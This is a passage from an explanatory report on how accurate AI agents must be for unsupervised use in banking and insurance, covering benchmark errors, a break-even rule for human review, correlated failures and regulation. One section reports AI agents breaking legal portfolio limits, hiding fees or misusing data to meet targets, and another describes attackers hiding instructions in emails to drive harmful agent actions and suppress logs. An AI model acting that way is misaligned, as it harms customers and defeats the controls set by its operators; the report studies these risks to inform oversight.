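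Delivery and technical failures, such as blank answer cells, caused another 15%. Building errors caused 11%, including a loan with 45 quarterly payments instead of 46. The last 2% were implausible results that a basic check should have caught, such as a product used by more than 100% of customers.

Stronger and weaker agents failed for different reasons:

| Cause of wrong numbers | 12 Claude and GPT agents | 8 Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen agents |
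| --- | --- | --- |
| Misreading or lack of judgement | 85% | 52% |
| Building, delivery or technical failure | 13% | 47% |

The Claude and GPT agents were more accurate overall because they made far fewer building and delivery errors, though they made no fewer misreadings or errors of judgement. Such mechanical errors may also be becoming less common over time, since Krumdick and colleagues found many in the work of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in April, though on different tasks.

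Arithmetic is also a minor problem in AI answers about company accounts. In November, *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 190 wrong answers by their earliest cause.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 76.3% | Used the wrong table and reported that Walmart's foreign income fell 8.9%, when it rose 65.6% |
| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 16.8% | Called 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations "the majority" |
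| Figures that aren't comparable | 4.2% | Divided a Caterpillar division's revenue by the wrong total |
| Wrong period | 1.6% | Compared Walmart's 2025 figure with Tesla's 2024 figure |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting error | 1.1% | Calculated a $6 million fall in Citibank's pension expense and reported a rise |

A single AI call assigned each label, and no person checked them. The shares are therefore approximate, but they would have to be far off for arithmetic to be a major cause.

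*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. In October, the researchers put 540 questions about company filings to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. About 99% of the scorable numbers from Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra matched the cited source or followed correctly from it, but 5–6% of the numbers passed this check and still described the wrong thing.

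For example, the researchers asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing lists that number for one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. On questions about group totals, more than half of each model's scored numbers were wrong in this way. However, the test covered only nine groups, and some of the errors occurred because the agents could retrieve only a limited amount of text.

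The same thing can happen when agents move money. *Bank-World* (October 2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, includes failures in which the total balance is right but the agent has violated a recipient's entitlement or an approval requirement.

Misreadings are probably harder to catch than slips. A broken formula often produces an error message, but 256 is a figure from a real filing, so a reviewer has to understand both the question and the filing to see that it's the wrong answer.

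### Breaking rules to meet a target

An agent can also understand its task but break a rule to complete it. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) studied this in November with 828 cases set in simulated economies. The agents managed investments, quoted market prices, gave financial advice, set wages or ran a sales platform. Violations included exceeding a legal limit, hiding a fee, discriminating, and misusing private data. The study used fixed thresholds to decide most cases and an AI judge for those that depended on wording.

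Among the eight models tested, the share of actions that broke a rule ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest rate, at 10.7%. The newest models weren't tested. Every case puts some pressure on the agent to break a rule, and cases in which the agent took no action are excluded, so these rates don't describe ordinary work.

In about a third of the cases, the agent had a target but nobody asked it to do anything wrong, and violation rates were still 10–30%. One set of cases limited how much of a risky asset a portfolio could hold. All eight models refused every time a user asked them to exceed the limit, but two of them exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when they had only a target for returns.

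The researchers also ran a 30-period test in which the target rose every ten periods. Every model stayed within the portfolio limit for the first ten periods. The target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. There were no violations when the target stayed fixed. GPT-5.4 had broken rules in only 0.3% of the single portfolio cases, but it broke them in 100% of decisions once the target became unreachable. A low violation rate under normal conditions is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do when its target conflicts with a rule. In a similar test with a minimum wage, however, GPT-5.4 and two other models never paid less than the legal minimum.

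### Why a benchmark score isn't a firm's error rate

Benchmark designers often choose hard tasks, while much of a firm's work is routine. Suppose a model gets 1% of routine cases and 40% of hard ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 20.5% if half the cases are hard, as in some benchmarks, but about 3% if only 5% are hard, as might be true at a real firm.

Other differences make benchmarks too easy. The claim files in *InsClaimBench* are synthetic and tidier than real files, which may have missing pages or conflicting evidence. A public benchmark also can't test a firm's private rules, and Dsouza and colleagues found that models did worse when the answer depended on such rules.

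The software around a model can affect its score as much as the choice of model does. In *JFinBench*, Kimi K2.6 scored between 44% and 75% on the same exams, depending on the software that ran it. When a bank connects a model to its own systems, it creates a combination that no public benchmark has tested.

Graders make mistakes too. Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault in their automatic scorer. After they fixed these, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers graded as describing the right thing rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the model's answers hadn't changed. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, an AI judge gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% on all 25 tasks, while experts gave it 70.9% on the ten they graded. A second AI judge may not solve this because, as *Bank-World* points out, two judges can agree on a wrong grade.

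Human baselines have a similar weakness. The experts who got 97% of claims decisions right were in a study that paid them the equivalent of 35 days of normal work. An insurer's own staff, with a queue of claims to clear, may make more mistakes. To know whether AI would do better or worse than its staff, the insurer has to measure the error rates of both on its own claims.

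## When is an error rate too high to go without human review?

An error rate is too high for unsupervised use if human review would prevent more loss than it costs. The tolerable rate therefore falls as mistakes become more expensive. If a review costs $12 and catches 60% of errors, a firm can tolerate an error rate of up to 5% when a mistake costs $400, but only 0.04% when it costs $50,000.

### The break-even rule

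Those figures come from a simple rule with four quantities:

- p is the AI's error rate per decision.
- d is the share of its errors that a reviewer catches and corrects.
- L is the average loss from an error that gets through.
- c is the cost of reviewing one decision.

Without review, the expected loss per decision is p × L. With review, the firm pays c every time and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is the cheaper option when

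p × d × L > c

The threshold error rate is therefore c / (d × L). Here are some illustrative thresholds for a $12 review:

| Loss per error | Threshold if reviewers catch 60% of errors | Threshold if they catch 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | 5% | 10% |
| $3,200 | 0.63% | 1.25% |
| $15,000 | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| $50,000 | 0.04% | 0.08% |

The best models get about 20% of payout decisions wrong on benchmark insurance claims. At that rate, if reviewers catch 60% of errors, a $12 review saves money whenever the average error costs more than $100.

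In the last column, worse reviewers make a higher AI error rate "acceptable" because the rule only compares AI with review to AI without it. If reviewers catch few errors, review adds little, and the firm may need better reviewers or no AI at all. *READY or Not* (2026) found that the assumed success rate of human review, not the agent's capability, determined how much of the range of reliability targets a deployment could reach.

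The rule also works in units of time. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts by other AI systems. Its instructions set each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5% (27/600). In almost every review, Claude checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the break-even point. At an error rate of 5%, where the two options nearly tie, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. Human reviewers may behave differently.

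The work involved in review depends partly on how much a person has to read. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran six document-heavy tasks from regulated finance on four models and calculated how much output a person would need to review to keep errors at 1% of the items. When a tool gave only answers, a person would need to review all of them, because nothing indicated which to doubt. When the tool also had to cite sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, although errors exceeded the limit in 3 of 20 configurations. Ahuja also points out that a person can check an extracted figure much faster than they can find it, while checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it.

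### Delay and wrong overrides

The review cost c includes the cost of delay as well as the reviewer's pay. If waiting for review costs another $8 per decision in lost business or inconvenience, c rises from $12 to $20, and the thresholds for the $400 and $50,000 losses rise to 8.3% and 0.07%.

Checking AI drafts causes much more delay when reviewers are busy. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts while other cases queue. Waiting time depends partly on the ratio u / (1 − u), where u is the share of the team's capacity in use. This ratio rises from 4 at 80% of capacity to 19 at 95%. Every minute spent on one case delays the cases behind it, so the best policy is to check fewer drafts as the queue grows. A firm might therefore skip a review on a busy day that it would have done on a quiet one, even though the AI is no more accurate.

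Missed errors also create work later. Suppose a team receives 1.2 cases an hour and spends 30 minutes on each. With AI, it spends 10 minutes checking each draft, but 5% of cases come back later and take another four hours. The average time spent per case falls from 30 minutes to 22. But in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the average wait before the team starts a case rises from about 23 minutes to 58, because a few long cases delay the rest.

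Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version of the rule that accounts for this. Review is worth its cost if it lowers the error rate by more than c / L, after counting any errors the reviewers add.

Suppose reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, and each wrong change costs as much as an AI error. For a $400 loss, the threshold for review rises from 5% to 6.6%. For a $50,000 loss, it rises from 0.04% to 1.7%, about 40 times as high. The second increase is so large because the AI is already right in almost every case, so reviewers have many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

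This is less of a problem if reviewers can pause a payment but can't change it. A wrongly paused payment might cost $50 instead of $50,000, which would bring the threshold back to about 0.04%.

Thresholds this low are hard to verify. By Lonkar's formula, a bank would need about 7,500 independent cases with no errors to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.04%.

### Costs beyond the sum at stake

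Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that banks need to establish the consequences of an agent's errors and who can intervene, as well as what the agent can do. Most of these factors affect L in the break-even rule, which can be much larger or smaller than the transaction amount.

The error rate threshold for human review is lower when mistakes are harder to reverse. If a bank can recover 90% of the money it sends to the wrong account, a $50,000 mistake costs it about $5,000 and the threshold is 0.4%, compared with 0.04% if it can recover nothing.

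**Harm to customers.** Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $3,200 claim for a flooded kitchen. If one in ten such customers appeals and wins, and each successful appeal costs the insurer $500 on top of the claim, the insurer saves about $2,830 per wrongful refusal on average. It would seem to have no financial reason to prevent these errors. The homeowner has a ruined floor and perhaps no money to replace it. L therefore has to include customers' losses, whether the firm counts them voluntarily or the law makes it pay for them.

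**Legal penalties.** A 1-in-1,000 chance that an error leads to a $100,000 penalty adds $100 to L. For a $400 error, this lowers the threshold from 5% to 4%. Regulators and courts may also react more strongly to a pattern of errors than to a single one. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that reliance on AI for key decisions could lead to legal challenges and financial redress.

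**Lost trust.** When a bank wrongly blocks a $60 card purchase, it might lose a dollar in fees. But if 2% of these customers switch to another card, and each would have brought in $500 of profit, the bank loses an average of another $10 per wrongly blocked purchase.

The two kinds of error in one task can also have very different values of L. One of Ahuja's tasks was screening the parties to an investment against a list of restricted names. A missed match is a regulatory incident, while a false match takes some staff time.

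### Twelve classes of action

A firm can't estimate L for every step an agent might take, but it can group the steps by how easily someone could undo them. The loan and claim examples covered five of the twelve classes that Hsu and colleagues use for this. Here is the full list:

| Class of action | Example | Reversibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read or retrieve | Look up transactions | Not applicable |
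| 2. Analyse or compute | Calculate a score | Not applicable |
| 3. Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully reversible |
| 4. Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome | Fully reversible |
| 5. Write to internal records | Add a case note | Reversible |
| 6. Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
| 7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| 8. Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partially reversible |
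| 9. Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| 10. File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and amplifies risk |
| 12. Delegate | Create another agent or give it credentials | Amplifies risk |

The order reflects consequences as well as reversibility, so blocking a card comes after writing to a customer. The last two classes are dangerous in a different way, because one mistake can lead to many more. Wrongly sending $5,000 is a single bad payment, but an agent that wrongly gives another agent access to the payment system may have enabled thousands of them.

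Judging by the class of action alone, Hsu and colleagues consider an autonomous agent with read-only access less risky than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for one-click approval. The sensitivity of the data can change this ranking, and the table leaves out the risk of data leaks.

The classes are only a rough guide to L. A misread invoice total is harmless in a draft but becomes expensive once another program pays it. Several agents can also jointly complete a task that none could complete alone, such as when one looks up an account, another prepares a payment and a third submits it. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify and test the whole chain.

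### Errors over many steps

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). To get 99% of such tasks right, it would need an error rate of about 0.05% per step.

A $12 review of a single step with a 1% error rate pays for itself only when an error costs more than $2,000. The same review of the finished task, which has an 18% chance of containing an error, pays for itself when an error costs more than about $110. A firm will therefore often do better with one review just before the money moves than with one after every step. The final review may catch a smaller share of errors, though, because the reviewer has to spot a mistake made 15 steps earlier.

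The 82% figure is too pessimistic if the agent notices and fixes its mistakes, as the better agents usually did with failed database queries in the underwriting study. But it can understate the damage, because later steps may build on an earlier error.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how many actions a firm should review, assuming that the harm from each unreviewed action grows as the firm leaves more actions unreviewed. Under this assumption, it can be best to review only some actions, whereas otherwise the best policy is to review everything or nothing. In the paper's example, if the basic harm per action is about a third of the cost of review, the firm should review 22% of actions. If the basic harm is 80% of that cost, the firm should review 92%, and if it exceeds the cost, the firm should review everything.

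### Scattered errors and shared faults

Suppose a bank's software makes a million decisions a day with an error rate of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, the bank can expect about 1,000 a day, and the number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. At $400 each, they cost around $400,000 a day, which the bank can budget for.

Suppose the software normally makes no errors, but each day there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong. An update might make it read the European amount "1.250,00" as 1.25 on every invoice. The long-run error rate is still 0.1%, but on a day with the fault the bank makes a million errors and loses $400 million.

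The break-even rule treats these two systems the same because it uses only the average loss, but a bank's board probably wouldn't. Real systems have some of both problems, and a test on a few thousand ordinary cases may reveal only the scattered errors.

Human review also has a benefit that the rule leaves out. If people check 100 random decisions a day, they will probably see none of the scattered errors, but they would almost certainly notice if every decision were wrong. They could then stop the system before it made the rest of the day's decisions.

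Agents can share faults that lie outside the model. Many banks build their agents on a common internal platform, and Hsu and colleagues warn that a compromised tool or overly broad permissions there would affect every agent at once. Separate reliability records for each agent wouldn't show this risk.

*Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI borrowers, running on three families of small models, chose from a menu of the same three actions over 15 rounds. When every borrower saw the menu in the same order, the market's total debt shifted towards whichever action came first, although the borrowers had no new information.

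### Treating an agent like a loan

Banks already have a standard way to estimate losses that are rare but expensive. They multiply the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt the bank would lose and the amount owed at default. With a 2% chance of default, a 45% loss and $100,000 owed, the expected loss is $900.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI agents. Both authors work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

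| Loan | AI agent |
| --- | --- |
| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action |
| Share of the debt lost | Severity, after any recovery |
| Amount owed | "Blast radius": how much the agent can reach |

For example, an agent with access to $40,000 might have a 0.1% chance per session of a harmful action that loses 75% of that money. In the break-even rule, p is then 0.1% and L is $30,000, so the expected loss is $30 per session. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would save $18 per session, which justifies a review cost of $12. If the bank halves the agent's payment limit to $20,000, review saves only $9 and is no longer worth its cost. A firm can therefore make unsupervised use acceptable without making the AI more accurate.

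Multiplying the averages of the three factors underestimates the expected loss if the factors rise together. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email that the agent reads makes a harmful action more likely, and may also suppress the logs and use permissions the agent rarely needs. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions, 3% of them under attack. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. About one session in 1,000 lost more than $373,000, and 98% of the worst 1% of sessions were under attack. The inputs are illustrative, so the size of the gap is too, but a bank that multiplied averages from normal days could make the same mistake.

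The comparison with loans also fails when money can't repair the harm. Banks hold capital to absorb unexpectedly large loan losses, but capital can't make leaked customer records private again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that firms must make irreversible actions of this kind technically impossible, and they prove that detection and reversal can't replace this safeguard. However, their proof assumes that review can't intercept the action. It therefore doesn't rule out having an employee check each wire transfer before it is sent, which can stop some of the bad ones.

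Even though reviewers could block such actions in the simulation, about 660 irreversible events remained per million sessions. This figure depends on the chosen inputs, but it illustrates why a small probability per session isn't necessarily reassuring for a large bank.

### When many firms rely on similar models

A bank that makes many loans relies on most of them not failing at once. Using many AI agents offers less of this protection when the agents are similar. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a single agent needed a buffer of $2,245 to cover its recoverable losses in 99% of cases. With 256 agents, the buffer per agent fell to $153 if the agents were independent, but only to $782 if they all used the same model.

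The same problem can extend across firms. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, only one good applicant in 1,000 gets refused by all three. If the banks use identical models, it is one in ten. The loss from each false denial is then larger, because the applicant has nowhere else to go, but no bank can see this in its own error rate. (Banks' errors weren't independent before AI either, since lenders often use the same credit-bureau data.)

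Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found evidence of this effect in hiring. In *Monocultural Biases*, they had ten language models choose between job applicants. With the models' basic versions, 5.6% of applicants were rejected by every model. With the finished versions, which had further training, 17.3% were. The finished models were better at picking applicants with relevant skills, but they also agreed more about whom to reject. Loan decisions use different data, so these figures may not apply to them.

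Buying AI models from different suppliers may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. This also makes a second AI model less useful as a reviewer, because it may miss the same errors.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found the same tendency in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to a gap between an asset's price and its true value. The rest was more similar among more capable models, whether or not they shared a supplier. Averaging over any number of such models could remove only about half of the variation. Seven models are a small sample, though.

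Whether this similarity does harm depends on the information the models receive. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, replacing random traders with AI traders brought prices closer to true values. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary saying the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were AI. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% under neutral commentary.

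In lending, the Bank of England is concerned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that firms hadn't yet adopted AI in ways that pose a systemic risk, but that this was changing quickly. It also reports that three cloud providers supply 73% of financial firms' AI infrastructure. The Financial Stability Board says dependence on outside suppliers is particularly hard to monitor because data are limited and AI systems lack transparency.

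The July 2024 global IT outage gives an idea of how much damage an AI failure could do if it spread through a shared supplier, as the outage did. The outage wasn't an AI failure, but it caused about $5.4 billion in losses, according to Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*.

### People make mistakes too

One objection is that this holds AI to an unfair standard. Employees also misread invoices and refuse valid claims, so a firm should compare AI with its existing process rather than with perfection.

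This is right, but it doesn't follow that AI can work alone once it is more accurate than people. Suppose an employee working without AI costs $30 per decision and gets 3% wrong. The AI costs $1 and gets 5% wrong. A review costs another $12 and catches 60% of the AI's errors, leaving 2%. The total expected cost per decision, including losses, is then:

| Process | If an error costs $400 | If an error costs $50,000 |
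| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee alone | $42 | $1,530 |
| AI alone | $21 | $2,501 |
| AI with review | $21 | $1,013 |

When an error costs $400, AI alone costs half as much as the employee, despite making more mistakes. When an error costs $50,000, AI alone is the most expensive option. Even if its error rate fell to 1%, a third of the employee's, AI alone would cost $501, compared with $213 for AI with review. An AI that makes fewer errors than an employee may therefore still need review, depending on whether a reviewer can catch enough of them.

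Employees and AI models with the same error rate can also pose different risks. Ten copies of a model might all start misreading the same field on the same morning, which ten employees are unlikely to do. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since a badly written claims manual can lead a whole department to refuse the same kind of valid claim for years.

### "Zero tolerance" for errors

No real process is free of errors, and trying to get close to zero gets expensive quickly. Some firms might still prefer to say that they accept no errors in an important process.

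A million decisions with a 1% error rate contain 10,000 errors. If reviewing each decision costs $12 and each round of review catches 60% of the remaining errors, the first round catches 6,000, at $2,000 per error caught. A second review of all the decisions catches 2,400, at $5,000 each, and a third catches 960, at $12,500 each, leaving 640. These figures are optimistic, since the errors one reviewer misses are probably harder for the next to spot. Unless an error costs more than $12,500, the third round wastes money that the firm could spend on preventing errors elsewhere.

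Zero tolerance makes more sense as a limit on actions than on errors. A bank can't guarantee that its agent will never misjudge a payment, but it can withhold the credentials the agent would need to send one. Advocates of zero tolerance are also right that a small percentage can amount to a large number of events. Nagaraj and Lee note that a limit of 0.1% per session would permit 1,000 irreversible events in a million sessions.

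### The cost of refusing automation

Keeping people in charge also costs money, which is easy to overlook because nobody records it as an error. In the example above, using employees instead of AI for a million of the $400 decisions would cost an extra $21 million, even after accounting for the AI's 20,000 additional mistakes.

But that total doesn't show who gains and who loses. The firm saves $29 million in handling costs, while the additional mistakes cost $8 million. If those mistakes are wrongful refusals and the firm doesn't compensate the customers, they bear the $8 million and the firm keeps the full $29 million. The firm could compensate them in full and still save $21 million, so requiring it to do so is a reasonable condition for this kind of automation.

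A lack of automation can also hurt customers. In the earlier queueing example, AI lengthened the wait for a team with time to spare. If the same team received 1.9 cases an hour instead of 1.2, it would be close to overload without AI, and the average wait would be 285 minutes. With AI, the wait would be about 168 minutes, even with the rework. For a family waiting for money to repair a kitchen, a slow, correct decision can be worse than a fast decision with a slightly higher chance of error, if they can get a mistake fixed.

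A firm that doesn't use AI is still exposed to other people's use of it. According to Wealth Professional, Canadian authorities warn that even institutions without AI have to manage its risks. The publication also cites a survey in which 91% of financial institutions were reconsidering voice verification because of AI voice cloning.

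## What do banking regulators and automated-decision laws require?

The main banking rules and automated-decision laws in the US, EU, UK, Singapore and Canada set no maximum error rate for AI and rarely require a person to approve each decision. More often, they require the firm to give reasons for a refusal or to have a person reconsider it if the customer asks.

Some of these rules are laws, and a firm that breaks them risks fines or lawsuits. Others are guidance, which describes what a regulator considers good practice. A firm can usually depart from guidance for a good reason.

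| Rule | Status | Error limit | Does a person have to be involved? | Reasons and accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US model risk guidance | Guidance | None | No | Suggests clear roles |
| US credit law | Law | None | No | Specific reasons for refusing credit |
| EU data protection law | Law | None | Usually on request | Information about how the decision was made |
| EU consumer credit law | Law | None | On request | An explanation on request |
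| EU AI Act | Law, with the main duties delayed | None, but accuracy must be "appropriate" | Someone must be able to oversee and override | An explanation on request |
| UK data protection law | Law | None | On request | Information about the decision |
| UK model risk principles | Guidance | None | No | A responsible senior manager |
| Singapore's proposed AI guidelines | Guidance | None | Depends on the risk | Board and senior managers |
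| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Guidance, from May 2027 | None | Depends on the risk | Defined roles for each model |

### US guidance on models

SR 11-7, by the Federal Reserve and the OCC, was the main US document on model risk management from 2011. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

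The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic and most fixed rules. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving".

In the earlier car loan example, SR 26-2 therefore covers the model that estimates the applicant's chance of default. It doesn't cover a language model that reads her payslips or an agent that pays out the money, and it probably doesn't cover the rule that compares her score with the cutoff. However, the guidance counts the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk, so a bank that checks its scoring model should arguably also check how often the language model misreads a payslip.

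The new guidance is also much less specific than the old, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) shows:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set frequency |
| The board's role | The board or its delegates approve policies every year | No specific tasks |
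| Independence of reviewers | Suggests ways to secure it, such as linking pay to the quality of reviews | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Models from outside suppliers | Banks should have a contingency plan | No explicit mention of one |
| Size of bank | No general threshold, though the FDIC later set one of $1 billion in assets | Most relevant above $30 billion |
| Consequence of not following it | Unclear | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

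SR 26-2 doesn't set a minimum accuracy for models. It mentions performance thresholds, but each bank sets its own. The OCC's policy, which CustomsMobile reproduces, is to limit numerical thresholds in guidance and to make clear that any it does use are only examples. So if the agencies write guidance on AI agents, it probably won't contain a figure like "at most 5 errors in 1,000".

The guidance in SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, but a footnote says the agencies may act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank stopped checking its credit model, examiners couldn't criticise it merely for departing from the guidance, but they could act if the unchecked model were approving enough bad loans to endanger the bank.

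Banks still have to manage the risks of generative AI and agents, even though the guidance excludes them. Another footnote tells banks to use their general risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out, but it doesn't specify those controls.

The agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. The agencies don't seem to have issued it by early December.

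### What US examiners ask about AI

Although the guidance leaves out agents, bank examiners ask about them. By June 2026, regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

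On 4 November the OCC published a framework that describes what its examiners may look for. Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify its uses of AI by those consequences, by how much authority it gives the system, and by how closely people oversee it.

Sixteen components then apply this principle to areas such as testing, privacy and cybersecurity. Several of them bear directly on unsupervised use, as Morrison Foerster describes:

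- Before deployment, a bank may write down what an agent can do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person has to review its work or suspend it.
- The amount of human involvement may depend on the number of decisions and how easily the bank can reverse them, as well as on consequences and autonomy.
- Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.
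- For more autonomous or consequential uses, the bank may test whether it can stop the system and carry on without it.

The third point matters because an average can hide a rare fault that makes every decision wrong at once.

Under this framework, a bank would struggle to defend an agent that releases large wire transfers on its own, but could easily defend one that sorts incoming emails. The framework neither forbids nor explicitly allows either agent, because it creates no expectations for banks. The OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has good reason to prepare answers.

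Banks also don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI. The OCC tells examiners to treat AI as something that can add to existing risks, such as credit or operational risk. A bank could therefore set one tolerance for payment errors, whether an employee or an agent makes them. (The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it. This was human-in-the-loop use.)

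The framework is for the OCC's own examiners, but most US banks have other supervisors as well or instead. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September, the agencies' umbrella group published its own list of questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. This applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision.

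The reasons have to be the main ones that actually led to the refusal. Regulation B says that it isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation suggests a way to find the reasons when a lender uses a points-based score. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed. Here is an invented example for the woman who wants a car loan:

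| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt compared with income | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 45 | 5 |

The letter should then say that her debts are too high for her income and her credit history is too short. It shouldn't lead with the missed payments, even if they sound like a more natural reason.

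This method doesn't work directly on a language model, which has no table of points. If a bank asks the model why it refused an application, the model may give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote in 2022 that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate and specific reasons. That statement was only guidance, but the duty exists without it. SR 26-2 doesn't affect the duty either. The CFPB's November 2025 proposal to narrow Regulation B mainly concerned discrimination and didn't remove the duty to give reasons.

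This duty probably limits AI in lending more than the model risk guidance does. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has said that using AI directly in decisions about individuals' credit raises more substantial legal challenges than other uses, according to Orrick (2026). An applicant who sues successfully can recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

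But the law doesn't require the refusal to be correct. If a lender's model wrongly predicts that a customer will default, the lender can legally refuse her, provided it gives the true reasons and doesn't discriminate.

Regulation B sets a statistical standard in one situation. A lender that uses an applicant's age as a predictive factor must develop its scoring system with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. Even then, the regulation doesn't limit how many errors the system may make.

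### The right to a human decision in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring human involvement in decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

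Article 22's ban has three exceptions. A firm can automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data such as health records.

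A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes this harder. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

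The court was worried that applicants would face a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as a decision. They would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Like the court, Hsu and colleagues consider how much influence a person really has over the decision, and they treat a system as unsupervised if its reviewers approve everything by reflex.

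An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In 2025 the same court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further for consumer loans. National laws under it were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive covers assessments that involve automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision.

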